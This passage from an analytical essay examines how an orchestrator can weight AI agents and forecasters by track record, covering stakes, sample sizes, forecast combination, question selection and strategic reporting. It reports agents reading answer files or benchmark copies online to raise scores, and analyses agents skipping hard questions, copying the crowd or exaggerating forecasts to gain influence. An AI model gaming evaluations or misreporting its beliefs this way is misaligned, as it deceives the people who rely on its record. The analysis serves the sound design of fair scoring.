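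Some owners may even be willing to lose money. Under the LMSR with *b* at 100, pushing the price from a correct 0.8 down to 0.5 costs about $19 on average if each winning share pays $1. That is a small expense if the forecast decides who gets a $10,000 contract. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, provided they notice in time and have the funds. The operator could prevent owners from spending their way to influence by giving every agent the same amount of play money and banning top-ups, but balances would then be another form of track record.

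Stakes also tie up money. A TruthMarketTwin seller had $18 per round for production, enough for four high-quality units. If the $8 escrow for a warrant had come out of the same budget, the seller could have afforded only one warranted unit. On an open marketplace, this would exclude owners who have good agents but little money.

Cautious agents may also stay out of a market, which keeps what they know from affecting the price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes markets in which GPT-5.2 traders could also invest elsewhere. In trial runs, agents instructed to avoid risk put most or all of their money into the other investments, and the researchers dropped them from the experiment.

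Someone must also decide who wins the stake. TruthMarketTwin's software knew the quality of every product, so every challenge would have been decided correctly. Suppose a judge gets 20% of disputes wrong. A buyer who challenges an honest sale then pays $1 for a one-in-five chance of $8, an expected gain of $0.60, so buyers profit by challenging every sale. This cuts an honest seller's profit on a high-quality unit from $4 to $2.40. If the judge is wrong more than 37.5% of the time, a seller earns more by cheating than by being honest.

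Claims backed by stakes therefore still need checking, though an escrow system needs a judge only for disputed ones. Stakes work best where the outcome becomes clear, as when a patch passes or fails its tests. A stake on legal advice may be impossible to settle, because the quality of the advice may never become known.

The hardest cases are those where the possible damage exceeds the stake. To deter deliberate cheating, the stake times the chance of being caught must exceed the gain. If an agent could steal $10,000 and the platform catches half of all thefts, the stake must be more than $20,000. If an agent with a $500 stake accidentally deletes a client's database worth $50,000, the agent's owner pays 1% of the damage and the client bears the rest, unless a court makes the owner pay more or an insurer covers the loss. The owner then has little reason to pay for precautions that would mostly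 protect the client.

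## Do past scores predict the next task?

Weighting agents by their track record makes sense only if those that did better in the past also do better on the next task. They may not if the difference between their scores was luck, the next task is of a different kind, or an agent has changed since it was scored. Even a long record misleads if the grader made systematic mistakes.

### How many graded tasks it takes

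Suppose one agent gets 80% of its tasks right in the long run and another gets 85%. An orchestrator wants a test that detects this difference 80% of the time and wrongly reports a difference between equally good agents only 5% of the time. For success rates *p* and *q*, the number of graded tasks it needs from each agent is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For these two agents, the result is 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 tasks each.

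| Success rates | Graded tasks per agent |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 |
| 80% and 82% | about 6,000 |
| 80% and 81% | about 25,000 |

The formula assumes that the agents work on different tasks. If they attempt the same tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured between language models, 540 shared tasks are enough. Hard tasks lower both scores, so the difference between them is less noisy.

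An orchestrator does not always need this much certainty. After 100 tasks each, the better agent has the higher score about 80% of the time, and choosing the wrong one leads to five extra failures per hundred tasks. A short record is therefore a reasonable basis for assigning low-stakes work, but a poor one for letting an agent act unchecked.

A team that assigns hundreds of coding tasks a day can collect 900 grades within a week. Forecasts take longer to grade because the outcomes take time to arrive. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the Good Judgment Project, a human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years. At that rate, 900 would take about seven years. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. The tournament repeats every four months, so an AI forecaster would need about a year to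 collect 900 scores.

Few models stay current for that long. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* first covered models released up to January 2026. By its next update, every leading provider had released a newer model, and the researchers had not yet been able to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, gets scores sooner by asking about events that have already happened. Its agents research each question in a copy of the web saved before the outcome. A forecast costs about a dollar, and a full run takes hours to grade. But when nine agents answered the same 1,430 questions, only 22 of the 36 pairs differed significantly in accuracy. The four agents behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another, too close to rank.

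### Averages, learned weights and the best single model

Studies of AI forecasters seem to disagree about whether an orchestrator should average their forecasts, weight them or pick the best. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents research a question separately. The paper tests several ways to combine the ten forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

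| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor model combines them without searching | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor model searches, then revises | 0.1125 |

Without search, the supervisor tended to overemphasise outliers and did worse than the simple average. The better supervisor first identified where the agents disagreed, then looked up facts to settle the disagreement. Its revised forecast replaced the average only if the supervisor reported high confidence in the change.

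All ten forecasts came from the same system, so weighting them by track record would have given them equal weights. Averaging them helped by cancelling random differences between runs, and the supervisor added a small gain by checking the work.

Alur and colleagues also combined their system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using weights fitted to past results. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The fitted weights gave the market about two thirds of the weight, and the combination scored 0.106 on questions not used in the fitting. On market questions from ForecastBench, the system alone scored 0.075 and the combination 0.079. The system's estimated weight there was 0.87, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

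*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for learned weights. The study tested whether two weaker models together could match the strongest model in their group. The data covered 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. For each of 1,121 pairs of weaker models, the researchers fitted weights on a random half of the questions and tested the combination on the other half.

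| Result on the test half | Learned weights | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs that did at least as well as both their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |

The group result overstates the advantage of learned weights because a group counted as a success if any one of its pairs succeeded, and groups had about 70 pairs on average. An orchestrator would have to know in advance which pair to use. Learned weights also do better in the other two rows, which do not depend on picking a successful pair afterwards.

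However, the test was easier than predicting future tasks. A random split mixes old and new questions and can put closely related ones on both sides of the split, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only one of them. The learned weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct forecasts that were too high overall, which a simple average cannot do. Peng and colleagues report that correcting the models individually does not generally explain the gains.

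Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Language models compared 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, two at a time, while fundraising was still under way. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each model's ranking and the amounts raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

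Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any single model, at 0.74. Combining it with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71, raised the correlation to 0.77, but the increase was not statistically significant. Every larger combination did worse than Gemini alone, including the three best models together, at 0.69.

Several differences explain these results. Bridgewater's agents were equally good and did their own research, so their errors partly cancelled. The Kickstarter models varied widely in ability but all read the same short summaries, so averaging diluted the best model without adding information. Peng and colleagues also had models of unequal quality, but they had at least 500 or so graded questions to learn from about how each pair of models worked together, and the thirty Kickstarter projects are too few for that.

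Following the advice to use the best model also requires knowing in advance which one it is. Csaszar and colleagues identified it only after the results were in, then repeated the test on 26 new projects. Across 19 models, performance in the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained among the best, scoring 0.63 behind a version of GPT-5 that scored 0.69, while GPT-5 Mini dropped from 0.71 to 0.49. The new projects were harder to rank, which lowered scores generally, but an orchestrator that had chosen GPT-5 Mini on its first result would still have missed better models in the second round.

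### Bot teams chosen by their record

Metaculus uses track records to choose a team and then weights its members' forecasts equally. In spring 2026 it ranked 173 bots on 198 questions and put the top ten on a team. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had also chosen for their track records, then competed against the bot team on 99 other questions.

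The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −12 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it reached −0.26 in the following season. The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

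Selecting which bots to include made a large difference. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences among them too small to distinguish from noise. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams.

A season's record was good enough to exclude weak bots but not to rank strong ones. The top ten in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question on the tournament's scale, and their confidence intervals, at about 8.5 points, were wider than that range. This supports the compromise of dropping agents with poor records and giving the rest equal votes. It is weaker evidence that past records predict future performance, because the questions used for selection came from the same months as the test questions.

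### Records from a different kind of task

Metaculus tested its bots on the same mix of questions it had used to select them, but an orchestrator often has to assign one kind of work based on a record from another. Princeton's tracker compares 15 agents on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions that often require browsing the web, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent that was reliable on one could struggle on the other, and the researchers warn that a reliability score from a single benchmark can mislead.

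Even on one kind of task, a success rate leaves out how failures are distributed. The tracker runs each task several times and calculates

consistency = (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while a second always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a record of 80%, but the first has a consistency score of 0.36 and the second has a score of 1. If the orchestrator can work out which tasks the second agent fails, it can send those to other agents. The first agent's failures are random, so a more detailed record would not help, although running it several times might.

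The tracker's overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents predict their own failures and cope with disruptions. The most accurate agent got 80.0% of tasks right but ranked third on this score. The top-ranked agent had an accuracy of 74.6%.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of task would address the transfer problem, but splitting 900 graded tasks evenly among ten subjects leaves only 90 in each. With 90 tasks per agent, the test described above can reliably distinguish an agent that is right 80% of the time from a better one only if the better one is right at least about 94% of the time.

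One solution is to start each subject's record at the agent's overall success rate and let results in that subject gradually replace it. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time overall but got only three of its first ten legal tasks right. If the overall rate counts as 20 tasks, 16 of them right, the estimate for legal work is (16 + 3) / (20 + 10), or 63%. This is well below 80% but above the 30% that the legal tasks alone would give, because the agent's overall record still counts.

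### A new model under the same name

An agent's track record is kept under its name, but its work depends on the model, the model's settings and the harness (the software around the model). Metaculus lets developers change all of these during a season, so a bot's final score can combine the results of several different systems.

Changing one setting can greatly affect an agent's performance. Metaculus ran its own bots with identical prompts, and the one using GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 11.3 points per question, compared with 4.6 at the standard setting. The higher setting also did better in all seven other pairs tested. If an owner lowers this setting to save money, the agent's work could get worse while it keeps the same name, model and good record.

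An agent's performance also depends on its harness. In a synthesis of its research, Metaculus (2026) reports that the top five bots in its fall 2025 tournament beat simple bots on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, which is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A model's record in one harness may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent using the same model in another harness will perform.

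Published scores often lack this information. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including undisclosed harnesses. Because of these gaps, they decided not to rank systems across papers.

An agent's record loses value even if the agent does not change, because a forecasting model's knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which performance on true-or-false questions declined by 21.5% over four years. Access to current information reduces this decline but does not prevent it entirely.

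A forgetting factor gradually removes the old results, but an orchestrator that knows an agent has changed can respond faster by testing the new version immediately. Testing it on 900 questions would cost roughly $900 at FutureSearch's price of about a dollar per forecast. On an open marketplace, it is hard to tell when an agent has changed. A buyer could require owners to declare new versions, or could rerun a small set of test tasks at random times.

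### Who grades the work

Random grading errors make records less informative. If a grader marks one answer in ten incorrectly, the agents that are right 80% and 85% of the time will have recorded success rates of 74% and 78%. The smaller gap doubles the number of tasks needed to tell them apart, from about 900 to 1,800.

Bias is worse because more data does not remove it. Suppose a model judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts 40% of wrong answers from agents built on its own model and 10% of wrong answers from other agents. An agent on the judge's model that is right 80% of the time gets a recorded score of 88%. An agent on another model that is right 85% of the time gets only 86.5%, and scoring more tasks would not correct the ranking.

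In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that stronger models more readily accept wrong answers from closely related models. An orchestrator can use judges from several model families and compare a sample of their grades with those from a person or an automatic test.

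Automatic grading can fail too. When Princeton's researchers audited their tests, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to GAIA, and that some agents went straight to copies of the benchmark online. A high score earned this way is weak evidence of how an agent will do on work that has no answer key. The researchers closed these routes. When they also removed tasks with grading errors, safety and predictability scores rose for almost all agents.

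Long-term forecasts may be impossible to grade for years. FutureSearch's method of asking about past events does not work for them, because a ten-year forecast with a known outcome today would have to start ten years ago, and current models' training data already covers what happened since then.

### Consistency as an early score

FutureSearch proposes judging agents by whether their forecasts fit together, which can be done before any outcomes are known. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers don't break any law of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria, which is implausible.

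A reviewing model checks groups of related forecasts for such conflicts and adjusts the numbers until they are consistent. The agent's consistency score is the average size of the adjustment per question, so a lower score is better. Princeton's measure instead compares repeated attempts at the same task.

FutureSearch applied the method to the nine agents in its 1,430-question comparison. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the smallest adjustments, 0.96 percentage points per question, and was also the most accurate. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the largest, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85.

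Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents without using any outcomes, compared with 22 for the Brier score. Consistency is therefore a less noisy measure, but two agents can differ clearly in consistency without differing in accuracy. The adjustments seem sound, since they improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly.

An orchestrator could use consistency to set provisional weights and replace them as outcomes arrive. It would still need to check that the forecasts are sensible, because an agent that answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. The evidence so far comes from nine agents on one set of questions. Owners could also run the same adjustment on their agents' forecasts before submitting them. This would probably improve the forecasts slightly, but the consistency score would no longer separate the better agents from the worse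 ones.

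## Can agents raise their scores by choosing easy questions?

Agents can raise their scores by choosing easy questions if the score is an average over the questions they answered. Suppose two agents are equally skilled and perfectly calibrated, so events they give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. The first answers only questions with a 5% chance. Its expected Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, and lower is better. The second answers the same questions plus an equal number with a 40% chance, for which its expected score is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Its overall average is about 0.144, so the first agent looks three times as good, although the second matches it on every question they share and also forecasts the more uncertain ones.

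A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it rewards honesty only on the questions an agent answers.

### The Sempere–Lawsen theorem

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions an agent should skip to keep its average Brier score low. If its average is *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* at most 0.5, the agent should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if it knows the probability exactly.

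As shown earlier, the best expected score on a question with probability *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), which an agent gets by reporting *q*. This score is largest at *q* = 0.5 and falls evenly on both sides. If *q* lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, then *q*(1 − *q*) is larger than *p*(1 − *p*), so answering worsens the average in expectation.

The second agent's average of 0.144 corresponds to a *p* of 0.17, so to improve its score it should skip any question where its forecast would be between 17% and 83%. Once it drops the 40% questions, its average improves to 0.048, and the range it should skip widens to between 5% and 95%. At that average, any forecast between 22% and 78% worsens its score whatever the outcome.

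The theorem describes what an agent should do if it cares only about its average score, and people or agents may have other aims. But a record can mislead even if nobody is trying to game it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 441 questions on Good Judgment Open, where users choose what to forecast. The 23,530 forecasters made about 18 predictions each, so most answered only a small part of the set. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared AI forecasters and found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

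### Comparing agents on the same question

One remedy is to measure each forecast against other forecasts of the same event. A relative Brier score subtracts the other forecasters' average score. Zong and colleagues also divide by the spread of scores on the question. Metaculus has a logarithmic version, the peer score, which Murphy gives as

100 × (ln(agent's probability) − ln(geometric mean of the others' probabilities))

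where the probabilities are those given to the actual outcome.

Under relative scoring, a hard question affects everyone's score, but an agent can still raise its average by skipping questions where it expects to beat the crowd by less than usual. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and the agent knows that it will not happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, while good forecasters tend to be ahead by 0.05 or more, according to Sempere and Lawsen. An agent with that usual lead would lower its average by submitting the forecast, even though the forecast is certain to be right.

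Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem, because every expected gain then adds to the total. But it also gives agents a reason to answer questions they know nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen prove that submitting the crowd's average forecast is at least as good as leaving a question blank. In the earlier example of three forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a patch that passed, the average forecast had an error of 0.16, while the three forecasters' errors averaged 0.22. An agent that copied the average forecast would have gained 0.06 without looking at the patch.

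A top-50 forecaster on Metaculus estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. These copies slow the crowd's reaction to news, because each new forecast is averaged with many old ones.

Relative scores also depend on which other agents answer the same questions. An agent with a Brier score of 0.15 looks good if the others average 0.20 and poor if they average 0.10, so it can raise its relative score by choosing questions that strong agents haven't answered.

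### Subtracting the difficulty

ForecastBench, the public benchmark of AI forecasting, estimates how hard each question is and adjusts for it:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

The difficulty of a prediction market question is the squared gap between the market price and the outcome. If the market prices in the opening example are also 5% and 40%, both agents match the market on every question they answer, so their adjusted scores are identical.

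The benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices and have no market forecast. For these, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. *An IRT forecasting model* does something similar using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

These estimates work only if the agents' question sets overlap. Suppose one agent averages 0.10 on one set of questions and another averages 0.20 on a different set. The second agent may be worse, or its questions may be harder. If a third agent answered both sets and averaged 0.12 on the first and 0.22 on the second, the second set appears to be 0.10 harder and the first two agents equally good. This assumes that the third agent is equally suited to both sets.

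ForecastBench's comparison of AI with expert human forecasters depends on chains of this kind. The humans made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that the model's standing relative to the humans was extrapolated entirely through other models. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and had announced a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

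Comparing agents only on shared questions is safer and can change the result considerably. Murphy's forecasting agent scored 73.3 over two rounds of ForecastBench questions, on a scale where higher is better. Grok 4.20 entered only the first round and scored 70.5, while Foresight-32B entered only the second and scored 69.3. On shared questions, the Murphy agent's lead over Grok shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, and its lead over Foresight grew from 4.0 to 5.6.

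That scale is the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted for its leaderboard in March 2026 in place of the adjusted Brier score:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score))

The index gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The change does not address question choice, because the benchmark subtracts difficulty before taking the square root, and it did not alter the rankings. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards overstating certainty. But with as few as ten independent questions, the best-scoring forecast is very close to the honest one.

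Adjusting for difficulty seems to work better than the alternatives. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, cites a simulation in which the benchmark's makers tested how well each method recovered the forecasters' true ranking. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

But the adjustment can also reverse the incentive. Across 423,396 market forecasts, Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market where its price was least certain. On average, their performance relative to the market was 0.035 better on the least certain questions than on the most certain ones, a gap twice the expert humans' overall lead over the market. For the 90 strongest entries, the gap was only 0.013. An agent free to choose its questions would benefit from picking the uncertain ones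 and skipping those where the market is nearly certain.

### A default score for skipped questions

Agents have little opportunity to choose easy questions on ForecastBench. Models must cover 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in missing forecasts at 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated agent's expected score on a question, *q*(1 − *q*), is never above 0.25, so the agent cannot improve that score by skipping the question. With this default, the first agent in the opening example would average 0.149, slightly worse than the second agent's 0.144.

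A more lenient default brings the problem back. If a skipped question counted as 0.10, an agent should skip everything between 11% and 89%.

The strict default also has a drawback, because it treats an agent that did not answer as one that forecast badly. Murphy left out results for the model Kimi K2.5 for this reason. The model submitted only 6.2% of its market forecasts in one version of the system, compared with 82.4% in the other, so the scores mostly reflected failures to submit. The default also penalizes specialists. An agent that is excellent on legal questions but leaves the rest blank would end up with a mediocre record.

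### Sleeping experts

The orchestrator can instead compare each agent with the group only on the rounds the agent took part in. Theorists call an agent that sits out a round a "sleeping expert". The group's forecast is the weighted average of the awake agents' forecasts. Once the outcome is known, the orchestrator multiplies each awake agent's weight by the probability that agent gave the outcome, divided by the group's probability. Wealth changes the same way in the Kelly market described earlier. Sleeping agents keep their weights, as traders who do not bet keep their wealth.

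The update leaves the combined weight of the awake agents unchanged, so the Kelly market's guarantee also holds for agents that sit out rounds. If all *N* agents start with equal weights, then over the rounds in which a given agent is awake, the group's total logarithmic loss exceeds that agent's by at most ln *N*.

In the opening example, both agents make the same forecasts on the 5% questions, so neither gains an advantage from them. The first agent gets no credit for not answering the 40% questions.

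An agent's weight can still depend on which other agents are awake. Suppose two agents in different groups each give the actual outcome a probability of 0.8. If the first agent's group gave it 0.5 and the second's gave it 0.8, the first agent's weight rises by 60% and the second's stays the same. An agent could therefore build up weight among weak rivals and carry it into tasks where the others are as good or better. The guarantee also doesn't help on questions where every good agent is asleep.

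### Letting the orchestrator assign the tasks

If the orchestrator assigns tasks at random, every agent faces the same mix in the long run, so a plain average compares them fairly. But random assignment gives hard tasks to weak agents. A compromise is to assign, say, 10% of tasks at random and calculate the records from those alone. Telling an 80% success rate from 85% takes about 900 graded tasks per agent, so each agent would have to do about 9,000 tasks in total.

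Assigning jobs by ability creates the opposite problem by lowering the best agent's score. Suppose the best agent passes 90% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, while its rival passes 85% and 40%. An orchestrator that sensibly sends the hard jobs to the best agent and the easy ones to its rival will record a success rate of 60% for the best agent and 85% for the rival. The better agent then loses influence because the orchestrator gave it harder jobs. Records therefore need to be adjusted for difficulty even if agents don't choose their own jobs.

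### When an agent should decline

Forcing agents to answer every question would discard useful information about which questions they know well. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on the 60% of questions it knows well, and 30% of the time on the rest. If it answers everything, it is right 69% of the time. If it declines the questions it doesn't know well and the orchestrator sends them to an agent that gets 70% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 85%.

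Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from an independent evaluation firm, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. On the version launched in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, so its lower hallucination rate did not come with fewer correct answers.

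Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the labs that train them, a reason to attempt every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. An agent with confidence *c* then expects *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) from answering, so it should answer only if

*c* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The firm's net score uses a penalty of 1. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this score with 54, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Claude Fable 5.1 must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon must have answered about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. The table shows how the two would compare under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

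| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |

An orchestrator should set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. The penalty should be low when the orchestrator wants guesses it can easily check, such as possible causes of a software bug, and high when it asks for a drug dose.

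A model can get a hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question, so Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also counts accuracy. Accuracy makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, a quarter wrongly and declines the rest, answering one more question is expected to raise its index score only when its confidence is above about 67%.

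An orchestrator can likewise record how often an agent accepts a task and how well it does on the tasks it accepts. To find out whether the agent is declining too much, the orchestrator could sometimes ask it to attempt a task it declined, without counting the result.

### Hard jobs on an agent marketplace

On a marketplace, agents or their owners choose which jobs to take, and a result similar to the Sempere–Lawsen theorem applies to the Beta reputation score. Taking another job lowers an agent's expected score whenever its chance of success is below its current score. An agent with 95 good results and 3 bad ones scores 96/100, or 0.96. If it takes a job with a 70% chance of success, its expected score becomes 96.7/101, or 0.957. An agent that chose jobs only to maximize its score would refuse this one, even if no other agent had more than a 40% chance of success.

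A new agent with a score of 0.5 gains from any job it is more likely than not to complete. Hard jobs therefore tend to go to agents with short or poor records, even though the clients offering them most need a proven agent.

Clients may be able to overcome an agent's reluctance to take hard jobs by paying more for them. If each percentage point of reputation is worth $20 in future income, the expected loss on the hard job is about $5, and a surcharge of that size would persuade the agent to accept. Clients who cannot afford the surcharge lose access to the best agents.

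Stakes give agents another reason to choose easy questions. An agent that earns a $10 fee for success and loses a $20 stake for failure needs more than a two-thirds chance of success to make money on average, before counting its costs.

Adjusting for difficulty would make hard jobs attractive again. Suppose a typical agent completes 95% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, and the platform scores each result against these rates. An agent that completes 98% of easy jobs and 70% of hard ones would gain an average of 0.03 per easy job and 0.30 per hard one. The platform would need a good estimate of each job's difficulty before anyone accepts it. Otherwise agents would look for jobs whose difficulty it had overestimated, and would still turn away clients whose jobs were harder than it had estimated.

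## Do agents report honestly when influence is the prize?

Under the Brier score, an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. But an agent seeking influence tries to maximize its weight after the next update, or its chance of getting the next job. If that weight is not a linear function of the score, the report that maximizes the agent's expected score may not maximize its expected weight.

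### How a false report can gain weight

Suppose ten agents have equal weights, and the orchestrator uses multiplicative weights with the Brier score and a rate of 1. Nine agents are certain that a patch will fail its tests and report 0. The tenth believes the patch has a 0.5 chance of passing.

| Tenth agent's report | Its weight if the patch passes | Its weight if the patch fails | Expected weight |
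|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 19.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.76 | 22.2% | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| 1.00 | 23.2% | 3.9% | 13.6% |

If the patch passes, the other nine agents lose most of their weight, so a good score earns the tenth agent a larger share of the total. The tenth agent therefore gains by overstating the probability that the patch will pass. Even claiming to be certain that it will pass gives the agent slightly more expected weight than an honest report.

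The gain from exaggerating is small and shrinks as the rate falls. At a rate of 0.14, which suited 10 agents and 1,000 tasks in the earlier example, the best report is 0.53. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) proved in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that for rates below 0.25, an agent's best report differs from its belief by at most four times the rate. With 10,000 tasks the best rate is about 0.04, so the best report differs from the belief by at most 0.17.

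Agents have a stronger motive to exaggerate in a Kelly market, where their wealth is their weight. Suppose a small trader believes an event has a 0.7 chance and the price is 0.6. Betting on its true belief multiplies its wealth by 1.04 on average. Betting as if the event were certain raises that average to 1.17, but with a 30% risk of losing everything. A trader that wants the highest expected weight after the next question therefore does better by exaggerating, even though honest betting is best for long-run growth.

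### The cost of honest weighting

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models this problem. In each round, every agent forms a belief and then reports a probability, which may differ from the belief. Once the outcome is known, the orchestrator multiplies each agent's weight by a factor that depends on the agent's report and the outcome. Each agent picks the report that maximizes its expected weight. One motivating example was FiveThirtyEight, which publicly rated pollsters and gave more weight to polls from those with better records.

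In this model, an agent does best by reporting honestly if the factor is a proper scoring rule. The factor 1 − rate × Brier score is one, so an orchestrator that aims for a low Brier score can get honest reports without compromising that aim.

For an orchestrator that must answer yes or no, the relevant measure may instead be how often it is wrong, which corresponds to the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. As shown earlier, the absolute gap rewards claiming certainty. Suppose one agent believes an event has a 0.49 chance, another believes it has a 1.0 chance, and the two have equal weights. Their average belief is 0.745, which favours yes. But the first agent does best by reporting 0, so the average report is 0.5 and the orchestrator faces a tie.

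Roughgarden and Schrijvers measured how much strategic reporting hurts an orchestrator by comparing its long-run loss with that of the best agent. If the orchestrator always follows the side with more weight, its loss is at most twice the best agent's when agents are honest. When agents are strategic and the orchestrator uses the usual weight update, its worst-case loss is at least four times the best agent's. An update that makes honesty optimal for the agents limits the loss to 3.41 times the best agent's.

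If the orchestrator instead picks a side at random in proportion to the weights, it can match the best agent in the long run when agents are honest. When agents are strategic, the best guarantee Roughgarden and Schrijvers found was a loss of at most 2.62 times the best agent's. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no method of this kind can bring the regret per task down to zero. These results describe the worst case. In their simulations, the honest updates had much lower regret than the usual one.

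The model measures an agent's influence by its weight before rescaling, which is a poor measure. Doubling every agent's weight would make them all better off in the model, although none would have more influence. In the ten-agent example, the gain from misreporting comes entirely from the rescaling.

### The weighted-score update

In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues measure influence by an agent's share of the total weight and propose a different update:

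new weight = old weight × (1 − rate × (own loss − weighted average loss))

In effect, each agent bets a fixed fraction of its weight under the wagering rule of Lambert et al., so the weights still add up to 1 without rescaling. Betting only a fraction keeps a good agent from losing all its weight on one bad forecast.

The weighted average includes the agent's own loss. For an agent with weight *w*, the gap inside the formula is therefore

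(1 − *w*) × own loss − the other agents' part of the average

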